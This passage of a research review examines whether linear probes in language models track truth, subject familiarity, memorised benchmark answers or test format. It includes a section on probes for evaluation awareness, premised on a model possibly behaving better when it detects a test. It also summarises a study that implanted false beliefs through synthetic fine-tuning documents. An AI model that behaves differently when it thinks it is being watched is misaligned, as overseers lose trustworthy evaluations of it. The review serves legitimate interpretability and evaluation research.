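They put 100 questions about unknown subjects to the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model and counted how often it declined to answer. Adding the "unknown" direction raised the refusal rate to nearly 100 per cent for every type of subject. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. The unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer when they added the "known" direction.

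Across the 100 questions, however, adding the "known" direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, while removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights lowered it much more. So the evidence that the "unknown" signal causes refusals is stronger than the evidence that the "known" signal causes invented answers. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the activations, so the experiment shows the directions' effects at unusual strength. The effects were weaker when Ferrando and colleagues repeated the analysis in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

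Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, seems to have a related mechanism. Components that promote refusal are active by default in its conversations, and components for known subjects suppress them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-subject components were active, so a probe that detected only known subjects would have labelled the false answer true. Suppressing those components strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

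*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats familiarity as a matter of degree, dividing subjects into ten popularity bands and adding made-up names as a zero point. If the signal reflects exposure, it should rise steadily with the logarithm of a subject's popularity. The paper describes its measure as one of familiarity, not truth.

These studies show that a linear probe could detect whether the model knows a subject, but not that existing truth probes do so. Ferrando and colleagues looked for components that predicted wrong answers when the model did not refuse to answer. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had an AUC of 0.73 and fired on text about undisclosed or unknown information. Wrong answers are more common for obscure subjects, so this component may partly track how well the model knows the subject.

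### False answers built from familiar associations

To separate recall from truth, researchers need false answers that the model produces by drawing on what it has learned about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama's name and Chicago often appear together, so the answer comes from a real association, but he was born in Honolulu. (Their matching example of a correct answer has Obama studying in Chicago, which is also wrong. He taught there.)

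Cheang and colleagues turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata into prompts of this kind. They then sorted each model's answers as follows:

1. They compared the answer with the database. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers.
2. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed.
3. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that it relied on what the model had learned about the subject. There were 1,406 of these.
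4. They called the other 7,381 errors "unassociated". An example would be a guessed birthplace for someone the model knows nothing about.

For each type of error, they trained detectors on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUCs, averaged over five random splits.

| What the detector uses | LLaMA, unassociated errors | LLaMA, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors |
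|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Activation at the prompt's last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Page views (last row) require no access to the model, yet they detected LLaMA's unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. This suggests that much of the probes' success on these errors could come from recognising obscure subjects. On associated errors, page views were useless and the probes were much weaker.

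Detectors tend to miss associated errors, and testing them on a mixture of errors can hide this weakness. Unassociated errors made up 84 per cent of LLaMA's wrong answers overall. For the most popular subjects, however, 14 per cent of all answers were associated errors and 34 per cent were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were associated.

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) also found that familiar wrong answers are common. In about 40 to 70 per cent of the errors it examined, the model's answer was more popular than the correct one. In 20 to 40 per cent, the model's answer appeared together with the question's subject more often than the correct one did.

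Training a model to refuse produced a similar failure. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. It then declined 82 per cent of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated errors. That was about the same as the 29.5 per cent it declined among questions it had answered correctly. Training it on associated errors raised the refusal rate for such questions only to 33 per cent.

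### How far the recall explanation goes

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. The way they sorted errors favours part of this conclusion. They defined unassociated errors as those that depend less on the subject than the average correct answer does, so a probe could separate unassociated errors from correct answers by detecting this dependence. They acknowledge that their results on attention partly follow from the definition. The low AUCs for associated errors are harder to explain this way, because those errors depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, which should have given a probe an extra cue.

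The best AUC for associated errors, 0.69, is still well above chance, so the activations carry some information about correctness. A better probe might detect more. The last-token probe used only the model's final layer, but Poulis and colleagues found the clearest signs of general truth directions in the middle layers. Detecting a weak signal may also require more than 2,000 training examples.

Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe predicted errors from the position just before the model answered. A truth probe normally judges a complete statement, including the claimed birthplace, and could in principle detect a mismatch that was not visible before the answer. Their result is therefore strong evidence about hallucination detectors of this type but weaker evidence about truth probes on finished statements.

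*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives another reason not to infer too much from a failed probe. A probe trained only on cases where the truth matched the answer the model was supposed to give could not learn which of the two to track, so it could fail in other contexts even though the activations still encoded the truth. Adding labelled examples where the two differed, along with more training data overall, raised the AUC to 1.000 in the model's final layer. A badly chosen training set explains less of Cheang and colleagues' result, because they trained new probes on associated errors.

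Detectors can also rely on the question itself. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that models make more errors in some fields and question formats than in others. A detector can learn that the model often gets history questions wrong, or that it often gets yes-or-no questions right, without using any information about whether the model knows the particular fact.

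An older debate concerned whether models give false answers even when their activations encode the truth. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with the answers of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate, sometimes by a wide margin. On a set of factual claims called CREAK, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4 per cent of the time and the probe's were right 71.0 per cent of the time. But outside CREAK there were few cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Most disagreements arose when one of them was uncertain. A probe can therefore be more accurate than a model's answers just by estimating uncertainty better, and a signal for unfamiliar subjects would help it do that.

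### Fictional places and invented places

Errors about real subjects differ in many ways besides familiarity. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) instead compared statements about fictional subjects, which probably appeared in the models' training data, with statements about newly invented ones. Neither kind of statement is true or false of the real world. They applied their method, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), to 21 open models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters in three domains: city locations, medical treatments and word definitions.

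| Type of statement | Example | Average probability of the key words in city statements |
|---|---|---|
| True | The city of Surat is located in India. | 0.236 |
| False | The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic. | 0.229 |
| Fictional | The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. | 0.167 |
| Synthetic, modelled on real names | The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | 0.022 |
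| Synthetic, modelled on fictional names | The city of Eustapor is located in Oklanian. | 0.021 |

The probabilities are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over affirmative and negated statements. They support the assumption that the synthetic names are much less familiar than the fictional ones.

To make the synthetic names look natural, Dies and colleagues used a program that measured how often each letter follows another in existing names (bigram frequencies) and generated new names with similar frequencies. They then searched databases and the web to remove any name that already existed. One synthetic set imitated the names in the true and false statements and the other imitated the fictional names, so unusual spelling is unlikely to explain every difference between familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

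They then tested how stable each model's judgments of true statements were. In the behavioural test, they put 100 fictional or synthetic statements in front of a true one and asked whether it was true, false or neither. In the probing test, they did not change the input. They first trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all the others, and then retrained it with one fictional or synthetic group relabelled as true. Both tests used the same measure, the retraction rate:

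$$\rho = \frac{\text{true statements accepted before the change but rejected after it}}{\text{true statements accepted before the change}}$$

The models abandoned correct answers more often after reading synthetic statements about unfamiliar subjects than after reading fictional ones. On city locations, the median behavioural retraction rates were 0.51 and 0.53 for the two synthetic sets, 0.27 for all fictional statements, and 0.17 for those that are correct within their fictional world. For word definitions, the corresponding rates were 0.49, 0.67, 0.34 and 0.29. However, a switch to "neither true nor false" counts as a retraction, and a long list of meaningless claims may simply make the models more likely to choose that answer.

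The probe's median retraction rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medical treatments and 0.08 for word definitions. The table gives the probe's rates with counts from all 21 models combined.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medical treatments | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, modelled on real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Synthetic, modelled on fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
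| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fictional, correct within the story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Random activations | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Dies and colleagues see the same general pattern in both tests, but the probe results give little support for it, and only the behavioural test shows a clear difference between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. In the probe test, fictional statements about cities caused more retractions than synthetic ones, which reverses the pattern. For medical treatments, random vectors that correspond to no text had the same effect as synthetic statements.

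### Changing the labels and changing the model

The behavioural test, with retraction rates of about 0.5, added statements to the model's input, which could change its activations. In the probing test, with rates below 0.08, relabelling changed only the probe, and the activation for "Surat is located in India" stayed the same. The probe's retractions therefore cannot show a change in what the model represents as true, and the gap between the rates does not mean that a model's internal judgments are more stable than its answers.

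Relabelling shows how the groups lie in the space of activations. A low retraction rate means that a linear boundary can place the relabelled group on the "true" side and still keep most true statements there. Such a boundary is easier to find because activations have thousands of dimensions and relabelling adds more examples to the "true" class. In the city data, relabelling the synthetic statements modelled on real names made the probe reject 97 true statements it had accepted, but also made it accept 461 of the 734 true statements it had rejected.

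The result also depends on the type of probe. Dies and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler probe whose direction runs from the average activation of one class to the average of the other. When they relabelled random activations as true, this probe's retraction rates ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. They reasonably attribute this to the probe's sensitivity to averages, but it confirms that the test measures the probe as well as the activations. The test would be closer to the behavioural one if it kept the original probe fixed and applied it to true statements that follow the 100 fictional or synthetic ones.

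In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) changed the model but not the probe's labels. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They then trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge statements and applied it to the implanted claim and the fact it replaced. For most claims, the probe classified the false version as true and the correct version as false. It did so less often for claims that contradicted basic science or history.

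This is evidence against the idea that truth probes respond only to known subjects, because both versions of the cake claim have the same subject. Past exposure alone does not explain the result well either, since the model had presumably seen the correct temperature many times in pretraining. The probe seems to track what the model currently treats as true, although fine-tuning may also have made the pairing of cakes and 450°F more familiar than the correct one. Instructions in the prompt also reversed the probe's classification of many claims, but the model often dropped those claims when challenged, so a high probe score need not reflect a lasting belief.

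In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes to tell true from false. On claims left out of their training, these probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the false claims about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. An implanted falsehood could be indistinguishable from knowledge to these probes if it was plausible and the model's training data contained little or no evidence against it.

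### What a truth probe must show on unfamiliar subjects

A useful test includes statements for which truth, familiarity of the subject and familiar associations predict different scores, much as von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from likelihood in their test. Suppose a model can correctly say where Obama was born, and a short passage says that Norminsk is in Jamoates and trades with Oklanian. Three idealised probes would behave as follows.

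| Statement | Probe for truth | Probe for known subjects | Probe for familiar associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Honolulu. | High | High | High |
| Obama was born in Chicago. | Low | High | High |
| Obama was born in Oslo. | Low | High | Low |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates (no passage). | Neither high nor low | Low | Low |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates (after the passage). | High | Same as for Oklanian | About the same as for Oklanian |
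| Norminsk is in Oklanian (after the passage). | Low | Same as for Jamoates | About the same as for Jamoates |

The Chicago statement matters most among the known subjects, because a probe can score the Oslo statement as false simply from how rarely Obama and Oslo appear together. For invented subjects, the important comparison comes after the passage, because without the passage the model lacks the facts, as it does for events after its training cutoff. Even without the passage, a probe that confidently scores every such statement as false is treating unfamiliarity as falsehood.

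A probe trained on ordinary statements should pass two tests before anyone treats its score as a measure of truth. It should separate the two Norminsk claims that follow the passage, using the same cut-off that it uses for known subjects. If it needs a new cut-off, familiarity is still shifting its scores. It should also clearly outperform a ranking by the subject's popularity, which alone reached an AUC of 0.87 on LLaMA's unassociated errors.

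## When contaminated tasks make activations reflect recall rather than skill

Researchers also use probes to test for skills, such as adding two numbers or working through a problem in steps before answering. They usually take test items from public benchmarks, whose questions and answers often end up in training data. A model that has stored an answer can produce it without using the skill, and a probe meant to detect the skill may detect the stored answer instead.

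### Storing an answer and using it

Contamination does not always raise a model's score, because the model can store an answer without using it in the task. *Data Contamination* (Magar and Schwartz, 2022) measured storage and use separately in BERT, an early language model trained to fill in masked words.

1. They split a test set at random and mixed one half, with its labels, into the Wikipedia text on which they pretrained BERT. They also mixed in the labelled training set.
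2. They masked the label of each test item and had the pretrained model fill it in. The difference in accuracy between the seen and unseen halves is their measure of memorization, *mem*.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the training set, tested it on the task itself and compared the two halves again. This difference is their measure of exploitation, *expl*.

Because the split was random, the halves are exchangeable sets, and apart from chance only exposure can explain a difference between them.

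On SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, both measures grew with the number of copies in the pretraining data. With 200 copies, mem reached 60 percentage points and expl almost 40. But with 100 copies among ten times as much Wikipedia text, mem was 15 points and expl was below 1.

The timing of exposure also mattered. When the copies appeared in the first third of pretraining, expl rose as high as 17 points and exceeded mem, so the model benefited from labels that it often failed to fill in. When the copies appeared in the last third, expl disappeared, although mem stayed fairly high.

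A probe is similar to the fine-tuned classifier in this experiment, except that training a probe doesn't change the model. Contamination may therefore inflate a probe's score a lot or not at all, and a completion test predicts poorly which will happen.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which the model writes out a whole solution. They pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text that included up to 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With up to about 10 copies, the models scored little better than uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04 per cent or less.

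Models this small can solve almost no MATH problems, so the experiment shows recall largely without skill. The doses were also large. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies equal a fifth of the smallest model's training budget and 2 per cent of the largest's.

A single copy of the test set measurably lowered the loss but did not raise the scores. Almost all the models fell below the lowest loss that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated any amount of uncontaminated training could reach. Activations might therefore carry traces of exposure well before the model's answers do. But the copies contained every test problem, so there were no unseen problems for comparison, and some of the drop in loss may come from learning how people write solutions to competition problems.

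### One problem, seen and unseen

Suppose a benchmark contains this problem: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" Solving it takes two steps, 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 50 = 46. To test whether the model works out the answer before it writes anything, a researcher trains a probe to predict the answer from the activation at the question mark. If the model has never seen the problem, a correct prediction suggests that it has done some calculation. But if it saw the problem and its answer many times in training, it could retrieve 46 without calculating, and the probe would do just as well.

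A probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly has a similar weakness, because it can learn to detect the model's confidence. Recall makes a model confident, so the probe would give the contaminated problem a high score whether or not the model had multiplied 12 by 8.

Probing for the intermediate result, 96, is a better test, since a model can recite the final answer, 46, without computing 96. But many benchmarks are published with worked solutions, so the model may have memorized 96 as well.

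Changing the problem helps more. With 13 trays, the intermediate result is 104 and the answer is 54. If the probe now reads 54, the model has probably calculated the answer, whereas a reading of 46 suggests recall. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies this logic to the model's answers. It uses two kinds of edits to school mathematics problems that models sometimes solve without writing out any reasoning. A small change in meaning should change the answer if the model is reasoning, but may not if it is recalling. A paraphrase should not affect reasoning but may disrupt recall.

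Researchers have also used new arithmetic problems to expose misleading gains from training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes how Wu and colleagues studied whether contamination explains why some models improve on benchmarks even when training rewards wrong answers. They found signs of contamination in Qwen2.5. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced lasting improvement.

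A new problem can still be of a familiar kind. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes exposure to the test items from exposure to many examples of the same task. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth. After 10,000, the next may require little more than completing a familiar pattern. Calling this recall would be misleading, because the model can solve problems it has not seen. But a probe that succeeds on such problems may fail on kinds the model has practised less.

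### The correct sum behind a wrong answer

On most benchmark items, the recalled answer and the calculated answer are the same. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by making models memorize wrong answers. The researchers trained a small four-layer model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of which had a wrong sum. For 3012 + 2473, for example, the training data had 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong sum was incorrect, so the model could fit these items only by memorizing them.

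The trained model reproduced the wrong sums and added new pairs of numbers, both almost perfectly. It had learned addition first. After 4,000 training steps, it predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled items, although it had never seen their correct sums. It began to memorize the wrong sums only after 5,000 steps.

Du and colleagues then examined the layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which token they favour. On mislabelled items, layer 2 favoured the correct first digit about 50 per cent of the time and the memorized one about 10 per cent. By the final layer, the figures were about 0 and 100 per cent.

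The 50 per cent may mean that layer 2 holds only a partial result. The first digit of the sum is either the total of the two thousands digits or one more, depending on whether there is a carry, so a model that ignored the carry would be right about half the time. Another test gives stronger evidence that the model could still add these numbers. When Du and colleagues supplied the first digit of the correct sum, the model completed the rest almost perfectly.

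They also trained a model on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again labelling some with wrong answers. The model must first identify Adam's mentor, Drew, to work out the answer, but it has no obvious need to do so if it is reciting a memorized one. A linear probe at layer 5 recovered the correct final answer to mislabelled questions more than 30 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

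Du and colleagues then removed the directions that let linear probes identify the mentor. As expected, this made correct answers to new questions much less likely, but it also made the memorized wrong answers less likely. The model evidently used part of the normal calculation to retrieve the memorized answers.

Recall and skill can both be present on the same item. Even if a probe finds the correct result in the activations, the model may output a different answer that it memorized, and a model that shows signs of recall may still have the skill. A classifier that must label every item as either "recall" or "reasoning" cannot label such cases correctly.

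It is unclear how often this happens in large models. Du and colleagues' model had tens of thousands of correct additions to learn from, and learning to add was easier than memorizing 2,000 arbitrary sums. But a model that has seen the solution to one olympiad problem many times may not have learned a method for solving it.

### How an answer forms across the layers

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, a later version of *MemLens*, looked for contamination in the way an answer develops from layer to layer. They applied the logit lens at the position where the model is about to write its answer and kept only the probabilities of the ten digits, rescaled to add up to 1. From these they computed the entropy at each layer $\ell$:

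$$H_\ell = -\sum_{d=0}^{9} p_\ell(d)\,\log p_\ell(d)$$

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread over many digits and low when one digit dominates. The entropy, the highest digit probability and the changes from the previous layer make up 24 numbers per layer. He and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on these numbers to separate contaminated problems from clean ones.

The study treated problems from two older benchmarks, AIME 1983–2024 and MATH-500, as contaminated if a model could reconstruct their exact text from part of it. The clean problems came from three benchmarks released after the models. On contaminated problems, a model tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers, while on clean ones its preference built up more gradually.

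| Version of the problems | Qwen2.5-7B: contaminated / clean items flagged | AUC | Llama-3.1-8B: contaminated / clean items flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% / 5.6% | 0.98 | 95.7% / 12.8% | 0.96 |
| Reworded | 63.1% / 2.2% | 0.94 | 63.0% / 4.1% | 0.93 |
| Small edits | 60.1% / 1.5% | 0.95 | 61.0% / 4.5% | 0.93 |
| French translation | 20.0% / 1.5% | 0.84 | 46.4% / 4.5% | 0.87 |

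Rewording left the ranking largely intact, as He and colleagues claim, but at a fixed threshold the detector missed over a third of the reworded contaminated problems. It still found far more of them than a completion test did.

It is less clear that the detector was responding to contamination. The two groups came from different benchmarks, which may differ in difficulty, and a model may settle on an answer early because the problem is easy. The 24 features also include the digit probabilities, so the detector could have learned that certain first digits are more common in one group's answers. Rewording a problem changes neither its difficulty nor its answer, so a detector that relied on either would also still work on reworded problems.

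The injection test avoids these differences by changing the model and keeping the problems the same. He and colleagues fine-tuned a model for 32 passes over a set of target problems, using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. The detector, which they did not retrain, flagged 2.2 per cent of the problems before fine-tuning and between 14.9 and 45.1 per cent afterwards, depending on how many parameters they had added. Over the same range of added parameters, the share of problems the model could reconstruct exactly rose from 17.8 per cent to between 27.2 and 78.5 per cent.

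This is good evidence that training on problems changes how the model forms its answers to them. But fine-tuning may make the model settle on an answer earlier for all mathematics problems, not only the ones it was trained on. Scoring similar problems left out of the fine-tuning would show whether it does. The detector also missed more than half of the target problems, even in the model that had learned them best.

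He et al. also applied a detector to the mathematics questions in MMLU. It labelled 94.9 per cent of them as seen, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy was 33 points higher on those questions than on the rest. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would a detector that flags questions the model finds easy.

### Contamination that spreads to unseen questions

In reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, contamination can also make similar unseen questions look familiar. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary data plus a random half of the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. It averaged 47.2 per cent, against 38.4 per cent for one fine-tuned only on the ordinary data. A simple loss-based detector separated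 the seen half from the unseen half with an AUC of 0.75.

Wang and colleagues then trained the contaminated model further on clean questions with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The AUC fell to 0.61, but most of the inflated score remained. The model scored 45.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for a clean model given the same further training. The fall in AUC came mainly from clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits the influence of unusual outputs on each update. Without clipping, the AUC fell by only about 0.02.

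Researchers also contaminated models that already had strong reasoning skills. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average score rose from 48.4 to 60.1 per cent, yet almost all the contamination detectors performed close to chance. The model had become more confident both on the questions it had trained on and on unseen questions of the same kind.

All ten detectors used generated text or token probabilities, so an activation probe might still have found a difference. But the result is a problem for any probe that relies on confidence. It also means the gap between seen and unseen halves, which Magar and Schwartz used to measure exploitation, can understate the effect of contamination. If training on half of a benchmark raises scores on the other half, part of the gain cancels out in the comparison.

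### A single direction for reasoning and memorization

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claim that a linear direction separates reasoning from memorization and controls the balance between them. To find this direction, they took the activations at the last token of each question and, at each layer, subtracted the average for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions.

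The reasoning group included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the memory group included PopQA, a set of factual questions. Hong and colleagues split the questions in MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark covering many subjects, by GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning each one needed.

"Memorization" here means recalling facts, such as the capital of the United States, rather than having stored a particular test item. A GSM8K problem belongs to the reasoning group even if the model has memorized its solution, and a rarely mentioned fact belongs to the memory group even if the model has never seen the question. The two groups also differ in task and vocabulary, so a direction that separates them could simply represent the type of question.

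Hong and colleagues tested the direction's effects by steering, as Ferrando and colleagues had done with their "known" and "unknown" directions. They added the direction for reasoning questions and subtracted it for memory questions. They tuned the amount on separate validation questions. The table shows accuracy before and after steering, in per cent.

| Base model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA |
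|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

The direction clearly affects the models' answers, but the gains on GSM8K and PopQA were mostly small. The large gains were on MMLU-Pro, where a base model can also lose marks by mishandling the multiple-choice format. Hong and colleagues also tested steering on 184 questions that the model had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction conflicted with GPT-4o's rating. Steering raised accuracy on these from 0 to 21 per cent, but almost any disturbance would have raised it, if only through lucky guesses, because the test included only questions the model had got wrong.

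The result most relevant to contamination compares GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers. Suppressing the direction lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where slight suppression even improved accuracy a little. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly answering from memory. This is plausible, but the new versions may also be harder, and harder problems could be more sensitive to any interference. A fairer test would compare each version with its original problem, at similar starting accuracy.

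In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) examined whether such a direction persists through further training. Nabi used Qwen3-0.6B and 400 questions, half from two mathematics benchmarks and half from two sets of factual questions, with similar lengths in both groups. A single direction separated the groups with an AUC of 1.00, but a classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.991, so vocabulary alone was almost enough to separate them. Nabi therefore calls the second group "factual recall" rather than memorization.

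Nabi then recomputed the direction in a public version of the model that had been trained with GRPO. New probes still separated the groups perfectly, but the direction had changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.45 across the layers and fell as low as 0.17. Researchers should therefore recheck such a probe before using it on a retrained model. The old direction may still work, because two quite different directions can both separate groups that lie far apart. Applying the old probe to the new model's activations would show whether it does.

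### Evaluation awareness and benchmark format

Some researchers use probes to test whether a model can distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. This matters because a model that detects a test might behave better than usual. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found that they generalised to real-world test and deployment prompts. But evaluation prompts often come from well-known benchmarks, so the probes might detect familiar text or its format rather than the prompt's purpose.

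Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the role of format with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova first trained a standard probe to tell benchmark questions (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) apart from real users' messages to a chatbot. A second probe trained on both of these and two more kinds of text: users' messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark-style questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which served as casually formatted evaluation prompts.

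| Text | Intended label | Standard probe: classified as evaluation | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue benchmark, opening lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently detected format. Recall of benchmark items cannot explain the 94.5 per cent, because the rewritten messages were new text. The probe also classified none of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as evaluation, although both are public safety benchmarks that the model may well have seen. If the probe responded to familiar test items in general, it should have flagged at least some of these prompts.

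Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the real distinction between evaluation and deployment. The evidence for this is weaker, because all the deployment texts started as messages from the same collection of chats. The probe could instead have learned to recognise that collection's topics, regardless of format. Testing it on a benchmark and a set of chats it was not trained on would help rule this out.

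Other probes still work when the inputs are reworded. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on questions about whether the model was under evaluation or in deployment, and tested it on reworded versions of other such questions. Its AUC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where rewording cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's own answers from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent. The probe therefore probably did not rely on verbatim recall. But rewording preserves the subject of a prompt, so the probe may still have relied on differences in content.

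*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls for content more directly. Its probe comes from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task once as a test and once as a request for help, so familiarity with the task cannot distinguish the two prompts. But the paper then applies the probe to two well-known benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and to WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The benchmarks differ from WildChat in familiarity as well as purpose. To isolate the effect of familiar benchmark text, a researcher could compare the probe's scores on GSM8K with its scores on GSM1k, a newly written set in the same format.

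## How to build a probe set the model has not seen

A comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k isolates the effect of exposure only if the model did not train on the GSM1k problems and the two sets are alike in every other way that could affect the probe. The second condition is usually harder to meet, because new text tends to differ from old text in date, style or difficulty.

The table lists six main ways to obtain unseen items, ranked from strongest to weakest, although a lower-ranked method used carefully can beat a higher-ranked one used carelessly.

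| Construction | What it guarantees | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random injection before training | Seen and unseen items differ only by chance | The results describe the models trained this way | Very high, but others can reuse the models |
| Reserved half of a new dataset | The halves differ only by chance, and one stays unseen while it is private | Developers may never train on the published half | Writing the dataset and waiting for new models |
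| Commissioned matched twin | The new items are unseen while they are private | Matching covers only the features someone thought of | Writing and checking every item |
| Held-out split of an open corpus | Researchers can search the training data for each item | The training data often contain near-copies | Moderate |
| Invented subjects | The training data contain no facts about them | The subjects are unfamiliar as well as unseen | Low |
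| Post-cutoff text | The exact text is new | Subjects and vocabulary change too | Very low |

### Random injection before training

The strongest method is to randomly choose, before training, which texts the model will see. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this with a family of open models built for studying memorization. They collected book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts, and randomly assigned most of them to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched any of these texts from the rest of the training data, which came from the web, because an item assigned zero copies might otherwise still have appeared there.

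Because the assignment was random, items with no copies and items with 64 differ only by chance, apart from exposure. If a probe's scores for the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, exposure must be the cause. Wei and colleagues also trained "standard" models on the same web text without the inserted items. These models trained on neither group, so a probe that separates the groups in a standard model must be responding to the texts themselves.

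The known copy counts also show how many times a text must appear in training before its presence there can be detected. The table gives the highest AUC that any of four output-based detection methods reached on the model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
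| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Researchers who rely on single copies should therefore expect a small effect, at least in the model's output. The timing of exposure matters too. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model showed no memorization of them.

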